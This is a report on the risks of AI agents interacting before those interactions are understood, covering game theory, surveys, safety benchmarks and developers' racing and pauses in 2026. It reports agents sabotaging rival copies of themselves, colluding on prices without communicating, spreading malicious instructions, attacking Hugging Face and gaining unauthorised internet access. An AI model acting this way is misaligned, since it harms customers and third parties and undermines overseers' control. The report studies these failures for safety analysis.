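# Deploying autonomous systems before their strategic interactions are understood

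## What the concern is and the terms it uses

Companies, governments and individuals are handing work to machines and programs that act without a person approving each step. These systems increasingly interact in markets, in shared code, on roads and on the internet. Some researchers and developers worry that systems are being deployed faster than anyone is learning how they interact, and that systems that passed their tests individually can do harm together.

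Suppose a pump maker uses an autonomous agent to buy 10,000 valves as cheaply as it can, and a valve supplier uses another to sell valves at a good margin. The pump maker tested its agent on recorded conversations with suppliers, and the supplier tested its agent on staff who played customers. Both agents did well, but neither firm has tested them together. The two agents then negotiate with each other and exchange several hundred messages before anyone at either firm looks. They may reach a good deal, but they may also hold out for prices the other side cannot accept and lose a sale that would have benefited both firms, or settle on a delivery date that each records differently.

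The firms are invented, but the situation is close to what Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They expect that as a firm's partners, customers and suppliers all adopt agents, its own agents will deal more and more with agents that the firm does not control.

### Three claims

The worry bundles together three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

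One concern is that people are deploying autonomous systems before anyone understands how those systems affect one another. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives a strong version of this concern. It states that interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber interactions that involve people before the world knows what makes agent interactions go well. This is a forecast, and the same researchers describe true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy. The data available today mostly measure the adoption of individual agents. In separate research, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers keep shared code, had more than doubled since late 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how often the agents in those projects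 interact.

Another claim is that interaction adds risks that tests of a single agent miss. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue that agents can produce harmful results together even when each does what its user intends. They imagine two states whose cyber agents, one attacking and one defending, both learn that aggression works and drive each other into an escalating exchange that neither state ordered. Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute, which carried out the Australian study, summarized the claim in a notice from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The claim would be false if testing each agent carefully enough could predict how the group behaves. *Multi-Agent Risks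 from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) narrows the claim by excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system.

The claim about preparation is that tests, rules and institutions lag behind. According to the SIPRI essay, AI laboratories do not routinely consider risks from interaction, and no framework requires or even enables them to test their agents against other laboratories' agents. A sceptic could accept the claims about timing and new risks but reject this one, arguing that contract law, competition law and trading halts already deal with the results of bad interactions, whoever or whatever is involved.

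The claims need to be kept separate because people have held some without the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the work of Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics it warned of had not yet emerged. The foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, thought the risks were real and that too little was being done to prepare, but it expected the deployment to come later. Lewis Hammond had already given a three-step version of the argument in a December 2023 talk, also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*: advanced multi-agent systems are coming soon, they bring qualitatively different risks, and too few people work on them. His first step is weaker than the claim about timing, since systems could arrive soon and still arrive after the safety work.

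### Agents, systems and strategy

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and programs that set petrol prices. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a firm can reduce it by adding checkpoints where a person must agree before the system continues.

An AI agent is an autonomous system built on a language model that works in a loop. A purchasing agent, for example, plans (get quotes from three suppliers), acts (sends the requests), observes the result (two quotes and a question about tolerances) and repeats, with a new plan that takes the replies into account. Reid and colleagues distinguish the parts that make this possible. The model does the planning. Software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input, and further software, called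 the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting* explains that a chatbot answers and waits for the user, whereas an agent responds to the outcomes of its own actions.

The loop also makes interactions between agents hard to predict. The purchasing agent observes the sales agent's last move and replies, and the sales agent then observes that reply. A test against recorded conversations breaks the loop, because the recording stays the same whatever tactics the agent tries.

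Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, even if nobody designed them to interact. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) applies the term to encounters between a firm's agents and those of its suppliers and customers. In some multi-agent systems one organisation could intervene, in others several could do so under agreed rules, and in others nobody could.

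A strategic interaction is a situation in which each party's best action depends on what the others do. Haggling over the price of valves is a strategic interaction because a good opening offer depends on how the seller will respond, whereas a buyer using a fixed price list only has to compare prices.

Words such as "negotiate", "bluff" and "collude" come from human dealings. Reid and colleagues use them to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without assuming that a program has understanding or intent. If programs collude in this sense, customers can be overcharged whether or not the programs understand or intend it.

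### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, has a standard example of sensible choices leading to a bad result, called the prisoner's dilemma after a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. The valve negotiation illustrates it equally well. Each agent can cooperate by being candid about its firm's real costs and needs, or defect by bluffing. The numbers represent how well each firm does, with the purchasing side first.

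| | Sales agent is candid | Sales agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent is candid** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Purchasing agent bluffs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both systems are candid, they quickly find the contract that suits both firms, and each gets 3. If one bluffs while the other is candid, the bluffer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both bluff, they take longer to reach a poor deal, and each gets 1.

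If the sales agent is candid, the purchasing agent gets 5 by bluffing and 3 by being candid; if the sales agent bluffs, it gets 1 by bluffing and 0 by being candid. Bluffing earns it more in both cases. The sales agent faces the same payoffs, so two agents that each serve their own firm will both bluff.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own. An agent that switched to candour alone would drop from 1 to 0. No other outcome in the table is an equilibrium. If both agents are candid, either can go from 3 to 5 by bluffing, and if only one bluffs, the candid agent can go from 0 to 1 by bluffing too. The only stable outcome is therefore worse for both firms than mutual candour, even though neither agent has malfunctioned.

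When each agent is tested alone against a tester who is always candid, a bluffing agent scores 5 and a candid one scores 3. Against a tester who always bluffs, the bluffing agent scores 1 and the candid one scores 0. The bluffing agent scores higher in both tests, so two firms that choose their agents by these scores will both deploy bluffing agents, and each firm will get 1.

The example assumes a single meeting, but candour can be worthwhile when an agent expects to deal with the same counterpart again. An equilibrium also describes the behaviour that the payoffs reward, and a given agent may not behave that way. Hammond and colleagues add that a fixed equilibrium can be a limited description of agents that keep adapting to one another.

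### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The prisoner's dilemma is one way an interaction between agents can go wrong. Hammond and colleagues classify the others by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals coincide. This gives three kinds of failure, which *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, also uses in its entry on multi-agent risks.

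Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same or compatible goals to act together well. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both models had the goal of clearing the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experimenters built in the conflict between the rules, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often this would happen on real roads, and the models (versions of GPT-3.5) are long out of date. The experiment still shows how agents with the same goal can fail when they follow different conventions, even if each convention works among drivers who share it.

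Conflict is the failure of agents with differing goals to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. Mutual bluffing over the valves is conflict in this sense, even though nobody fights. A case closer to a fight arose when Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Every model the company tried soon treated the other copies as saboteurs and began sabotaging them, for example by locking their accounts and running scripts that shut down their processes. All three could have done better by calling a truce and asking a person to settle which language was wanted, and in some runs they did so.

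Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Intent and secret messages are therefore poor signs of collusion among programs.

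Training agents to be more cooperative across the board would help with the other two failures but make collusion worse. If the players in the payoff table are two competing sellers instead of a buyer and a seller, moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a price agreement, and their customers pay for it. The same ability to find mutual gains that makes an agent a good negotiator would also help it collude with competitors.

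Better models may reduce some failures between agents more than others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion arise from the agents' incentives, and agents that pursue those incentives more skillfully could make both worse.

The same work lists seven risk factors, conditions that can bring on any of these failures:

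- **Information asymmetries.** One agent knows what another does not. A buyer and a seller who each hide their limit can miss a price that suits both.
- **Network effects.** Small changes spread through connected agents. When GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles again and again, its score on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version.
- **Selection pressures.** Training, competition and users' choices favour some traits over others. Rewarding agents for beating rivals may breed aggression.
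- **Destabilising dynamics.** Agents that react to one another can enter runaway loops. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
- **Commitment problems.** Agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise lose deals that depend on trust, while agents that can bind themselves can also make credible threats.
- **Emergent agency.** A group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has, as a termite colony builds a mound that no termite could.
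- **Multi-agent security.** Connections between agents open new lines of attack, such as a malicious instruction that each infected agent passes on to the next.

These factors overlap, and one can follow from another. For example, hidden information can start a dispute, rapid reactions can escalate it, and lack of trust can keep the parties from ending it. The evidence is much stronger for some factors than for others. Runaway loops have occurred in real markets, but Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents and called their discussion of it speculative.

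### Kinds of evidence

Surveys of products, firms and experts can provide evidence about timing and preparation by showing how many organisations use agents, what testing developers disclose and what specialists expect. Mathematical theory can show whether a system made of safe parts is guaranteed to be safe, but only under stated assumptions.

Laboratory experiments show how particular models behave when a researcher controls which ones interact, and changing one condition at a time can show what causes the behaviour. Simulated markets and wars run many agents for many rounds, which gives slow trends and sudden breakdowns time to appear. In both experiments and simulations, the researcher chooses the rules and the stakes. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with tools and memory, argues that existing safety evaluations are often too constrained and hard to map to real deployments. Trials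 in open settings partly address this because people and agents can do things that nobody scripted, but causes are harder to isolate.

Only records of deployed systems can show how much harm has occurred in practice. The longest records cover share trading, fuel pricing and driverless taxis, where most programs are simpler than today's language-model agents. Incident reports from laboratories and testers cover the newest agents and prove that a given failure can happen outside a planned experiment. However, these reports seldom include the number of encounters that went well, so nobody can use them to calculate how often agents fail.

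## Surveys of products, firms and experts

The claim that deployment is ahead of safety work compares how widely organisations use agents with how much anyone has done to learn how those agents behave together. Surveys give rough figures for both. They are weakest on how often agents from different organisations already interact, which matters a great deal to the claim.

### How many firms use agents

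In June and July 2025 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies, and 62% of respondents reported that their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The 62% and 40% figures are not comparable, because scaling is a more advanced stage than experimenting and the later figure covers only large firms. The rise from 27% to 40% is more useful for the claim about timing, because both figures measure scaling among large firms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 survey but warns that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

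Like Anthropic's GitHub figure, these surveys count adopters, not encounters between agents, which could grow faster than adoption. For illustration, if 27% of the firms in a market used agents for outside dealings and firms paired off at random, both sides would have an agent in about 7% of pairings. At 40%, the share would more than double, to 16%. The real shares could be far lower, because a firm can scale agents for purely internal work.

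Product features give a little indirect evidence of interaction between agents. Of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. Only six support the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents exchange messages and tasks directly, and all six are platforms for businesses. Agents that support a protocol may not use it to interact with each other, and agents can also interact without one, through email, a web page or an online marketplace.

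Meetings between AI agents would be hard to count even for the firms involved, because a supplier whose sales agent negotiates a deal may have no reliable way to know whether the other party was a person or another agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice of telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI system. Six agents send websites the same kind of identifier as a person's Chrome browser, from home or local network addresses. Seven publish stable identifiers and address ranges that a website can check. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets the receiving site confirm where they came from.

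### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index is a detailed record of what developers disclose about agents on the market. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates, which they found through research queries to language models and checked against three existing lists. They kept a product only if it qualified as an agent, meaning it could do most of a task without continuous supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things in its environment and adapt to new tasks. In practice, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls in a row without help and write to a computer as well as read from it, among other things.

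To count as important enough to include, a product also needed heavy search traffic, many followers on GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry safety groups or had signed public safety commitments. It had to be sold publicly or released for free, usable without programming skill, and designed for general use. The cutoff was 31 December 2025. Thirty agents met the criteria: 12 chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code; five agents that operate a browser or a whole device, such as Perplexity's Comet; and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for routine work, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

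Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each researcher handled the same kinds of field for every agent, so that one person judged all the approval controls, for example, by the same standard. Another annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They used only public material and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own.

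Developers released 24 of the 30 agents, or gave them major agentic features, during 2024 and 2025. This is consistent with rapid deployment, but it partly reflects the selection criteria. A sample of the most prominent products at the end of 2025 that can chain tool calls unaided will mostly contain recent ones.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. The gaps are unevenly spread, as the counts below show. The last column uses a five-level scale on which the user directs everything at level 1 and only watches at level 5.

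| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information | Usual level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 1 to 3 for ordinary chat, higher for some modes |
| Browser and device agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | Often 3 to 5 once deployed |

The least public information is available about the types of agent that run with the least supervision. Comet, for example, carries out a task from start to finish once the user asks for it. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluation of it, no third-party testing and no documented way of containing it apart from defences against malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The lack of information is partly excusable for companies that provide business platforms, because the customer configures the agent, often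 to start by itself when an email arrives or a record changes, and the provider cannot foresee every use.

Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety test results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had their own system card, the document in which a developer reports a system's tests and known risks at release: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) A card for the underlying model is not enough, because the harness and scaffold also affect what an agent does. Developers were more willing to publish results from capability tests, with nine reporting scores.

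This is limited evidence that safety work lags, because firms may run tests they do not disclose. The researchers wrote "none found" where they saw nothing public and "none" only where they had confirmed absence, so a firm that tests carefully in private can look the same in their data as one that tests nothing. They also recorded features of the agent rather than of its underlying model, so thorough work on the model may leave an agent's entries blank. Developers had four weeks to correct the record, but only 23 per cent replied at all and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so most of the blanks remain unexplained.

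The Index also measures disclosure at only one point in time. An earlier edition covered 2024, but it used broader criteria and different fields, so comparing the two cannot show whether disclosure is falling further behind deployment or catching up. The blank fields do show how little an outsider can find out. For example, a valve supplier deciding whether its agent should deal with a customer's agent cannot use tests that the customer's software vendor has kept private.

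Nearly all the indexed agents also depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The researchers see this as a danger, because a fault in one model family could affect many products, but also as a convenience, because testers can concentrate on a few models. For interacting agents, the danger includes correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a context or an environment.

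### Tests of groups in system cards and benchmarks

The Index findings on interaction cover protocols and identification, not how agents behave once they meet. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that system cards contain very few tests of that behaviour. He says that the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has some basic evaluations of what agents can do together, and that the only other multi-agent evaluation in any system card is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which agents compete to make money.

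Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in the problem he finds neglected, but his claim is easy to check against published documents. The claim is dated 26 August 2026, so it doesn't cover cards that developers have issued since.

He distinguishes what a group of agents can do from what it is inclined to do, and argues that current evaluations miss both. Testing one agent might in principle reveal the same bad behaviour that appears in a group. But it could not show how that behaviour would develop as agents copied, encouraged or informed one another, or what the group could achieve that its members could not achieve alone.

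However, a count of system cards understates how much developers test groups of models. The Anthropic experiments in which copies of a model sabotaged each other's code and sellers matched prices appeared as separate research, and developers may run other group tests without publishing them. Still, almost no system cards include group tests, so these tests are not yet a regular part of what developers report when they release a model.

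A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different people test different models in the same way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether agents behave safely when they can act. Nine have multi-agent risk as a main target, so some independent researchers are already studying how agents interact. Of the ten kinds of risk in the review, multi-agent risk is the main target of the most benchmarks, followed by memory tampering with seven and loss of human control with six.

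Three of them concern collusion. One of these, ColludeBench, looks for secret coordination in settings including a two-seller market, an auction and peer review. Two others deal with leaks of private information. The remaining four mostly study how harmful behaviour spreads or how an attacker can exploit a group. PsySafe, for example, gives hostile personality traits to one or more agents and measures whether the others follow.

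Some of the results could only have come from testing agents together. AgentLeak runs 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and company business, and found that auditing only final outputs misses 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents also pass private details to one another in internal messages. SafeAgents compares ways of organising agents for the same kind of work. On one set of coding tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group under a central coordinator. These figures show that the arrangement of agents can change the result, but they describe deliberately hostile conditions and do not indicate how often ordinary groups fail.

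The review labels coverage of multi-agent risk "High", but the nine benchmarks have several limitations. All nine run in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from real systems, and give the agents a restricted set of tools. Six score safety but not whether the agents still do their job, so a group that refused every request could appear perfectly safe. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026. Li and colleagues found no benchmark for cascading failures, in which one agent's error passes to others and grows, or for coordination that emerges over long periods in working deployments. Judging by the review's descriptions, none of the nine focuses mainly on miscoordination either.

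Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four of the 40 benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement. It came to 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, which is no evidence of agreement. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the four benchmarks cover different risks and none of them tests groups of agents. But if established tests of single agents give such different safety rankings, the nine newer tests of groups are unlikely to show reliably which of any two products is safer.

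The count of nine also depends on judgement. One author first assigned benchmarks to risks, and the team then used three language models to flag doubtful entries. The team says this is no substitute for independent coding by a second person. A stricter reader might count eight or ten, which would not change the overall finding.

Together, the review and Anderson's count suggest that a shortage of tests is only part of the problem. Researchers had published nine multi-agent safety benchmarks by March 2026, but in August Anderson could find only one multi-agent evaluation in system cards other than the one for Claude Opus 5. Developers are either not using the existing tests or not reporting their use in system cards.

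### How experts rate the risk

Other surveys ask experts how serious they think the risks are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

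Participants judged severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and 109 claimed it for multi-agent risks. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

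The definition of multi-agent risk came from the AI risk repository and covered conflict, collusion and most of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list.

Experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five most severe of the 24 risks. Multi-agent risk was not among them, though the ranking is not sharp, since the top five scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. It was also not among the five risks that the whole panel most often picked as a top concern. Even with practical mitigations in place, experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five a chance above 10%. Multi-agent risk was not one of those five, so its figure is between 5% and 10%.

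Competitive dynamics bears more directly on the claim about timing. Saeri and colleagues defined it as a race in which developers or states deploy AI quickly for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from such a race at 16.6% if current practice continues, and at about 7% with mitigations. The panel was therefore more worried about haste than about interaction between agents. Someone could cite the survey to support the claim about timing, but also to argue against giving priority to the claim about interaction.

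Experts disagreed in written comments about whether multi-agent systems are a risk of their own, which complicates the ranking. One called them "more a catalyst of other risks" and thought that transparency and controls on deployed systems could deal with much of the trouble. On that view, a cyberattack by a group of agents belongs under cyberattacks, and the multi-agent category gets a modest score however much the agents' interaction contributed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the survey used separate labels for overlapping categories. Multi-agent risk can therefore rank in the middle even if interaction between agents makes several higher-ranked risks worse.

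Others on the panel were far more alarmed. One compared releasing millions of agents to releasing a virus or an invasive species, and feared that people would come to depend on the resulting system too heavily to switch it off and find out what had gone wrong. Another worried less about the first highly capable system than about many systems working together faster than people could oversee them. The two sides differ over whether controls on individual systems would be enough. If so, interactions between systems need little separate preparation. But much of the first expert's remedy fails if a group can behave badly while each member stays within its limits.

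Participants also disagreed about responsibility. One held that infrastructure providers, the firms that supply computing power and networks, should be responsible for much of the risk because agents' messages travel over their services and they could require authentication. Saeri and colleagues use this question as their example of a disagreement that more data cannot resolve, because it depends on how far back along a chain of causes blame should go. Some participants did change their opinions. After reading the others' reasons, one expert raised the vulnerability of education from minimal to high, arguing that tutoring, grading and administrative agents could combine private student data or repeat one another's errors.

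The researchers chose the published comments to be both representative and distinct, so the comments can't be used to count how many experts held each view. The numbers are also opinions. People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although their threshold was 800 million deaths instead of one million. Only nine of the participants worked at frontier AI companies, where people would know most about unpublished tests. The last round closed in November 2025, well before the incidents of summer 2026 that Anderson describes, so specialists gave their ratings before they had seen large groups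 of agents coordinate in an attack.

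## Why developers and users deploy before the risks are understood

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed worried more about developers racing one another than about agents interacting. Such a race is one explanation for why deployment runs ahead of safety work. Firms that adopt agents may also deploy them early because others bear some of the harm, or because nobody can fully test in advance how their agents will interact with agents that belong to someone else. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A developer that wants to be careful in a race needs a rule that also binds its rivals. Better tests would not change the behaviour of a firm whose agents mostly harm people outside it.

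### Competition between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.3, there is a 70% chance of disaster, however careful the other teams were.

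A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can stay behind, with an expected payoff of s(1 − e). It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, with an expected payoff of about s − D. Overtaking is better for the follower whenever s is greater than D/e, so the leader chooses D/e, or total safety if D/e is above 1.

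With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. The follower then expects 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower would expect 0.4 from staying behind and 0.5 from overtaking. The follower's temptation to overtake therefore determines how much risk the leader takes, even though the follower never builds anything.

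Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams' capabilities are random, for different levels of knowledge about those capabilities. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 40% |
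| Only their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the two strongest are likely to be closer together. More information about who is ahead usually increases the danger too, since a leader that can see a close rival knows it has to cut precautions. But if each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team seldom wins against a large field. Nothing in the model supports keeping safety findings secret, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can undermine the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

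The model has one winner and one moment of danger, so it fits a race to build the first transformative system better than it fits the market for agents, where dozens of products are on sale at once and harm can come from how they interact. It can still explain why a developer would skimp on slow precautions, such as testing an agent against other companies' agents.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of such a disaster does not affect a racer's decision about whether to move first, because waiting does not protect it from a disaster that someone else causes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the conclusion that racing is therefore in each side's interest, arguing that racing increases the danger and makes opponents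 more likely to race. The disagreement is mostly about how much danger one racer's speed adds and whether its rivals would respond to restraint.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories choosing how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable, from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory considers only the third of the danger it adds that falls on itself. In the model, racing laboratories make this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds all three.

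Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. He also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. Because he assumes a fast race and works out what follows, the model is not evidence that laboratories are racing. If the whole period takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would lead laboratories to spend half their computing power on research.

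There is a little direct evidence on how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a higher immediate payoff but raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. They capped that risk at 10%, 60% or 90% and predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference between the two, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

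In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by about 80%. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings are consistent with the race model, but they need to be repeated in an experiment designed to test them, and a short game between volunteers is very different from a company's decision-making.

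### What the laboratories did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, because a developer with no lead can't take precautions without falling behind.

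In July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. He says people then argued about when slowing down would be wise and whether it made sense even to prepare.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had its agents attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Afterwards the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new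 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and with China, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit speed, so in his model each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

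On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. He calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs continued, dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and Anthropic would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

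Critics doubted the delay for different reasons. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It also points out that releases continued, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants much more because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei, by contrast, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

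Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing is some of the better evidence that the company feels the pressure of a race, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The filing, which Tech Trenches quotes, disclosed the delay and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June. The race model predicts that a leader will give up part of its lead for safety, so short voluntary pauses do not refute it.

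The race model fits OpenAI's behaviour less well. OpenAI paused after specific failures, but the model doesn't include near misses that a team could learn from. Incidents seem to have changed the company's plans when years of general warnings had not, though the evidence is only two pauses and one shelved release.

Laboratory leaders have also asked for laws that would bind every company. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that Amodei wants Congress to require audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. One would expect such proposals from companies that would slow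 down if their rivals had to, but companies seeking an advantage over smaller competitors might make them too. Sacrifices that companies make before any law exists are better evidence of sincerity, and there have been some. By early December, however, Congress had passed nothing that would show how the companies behave under a common rule.

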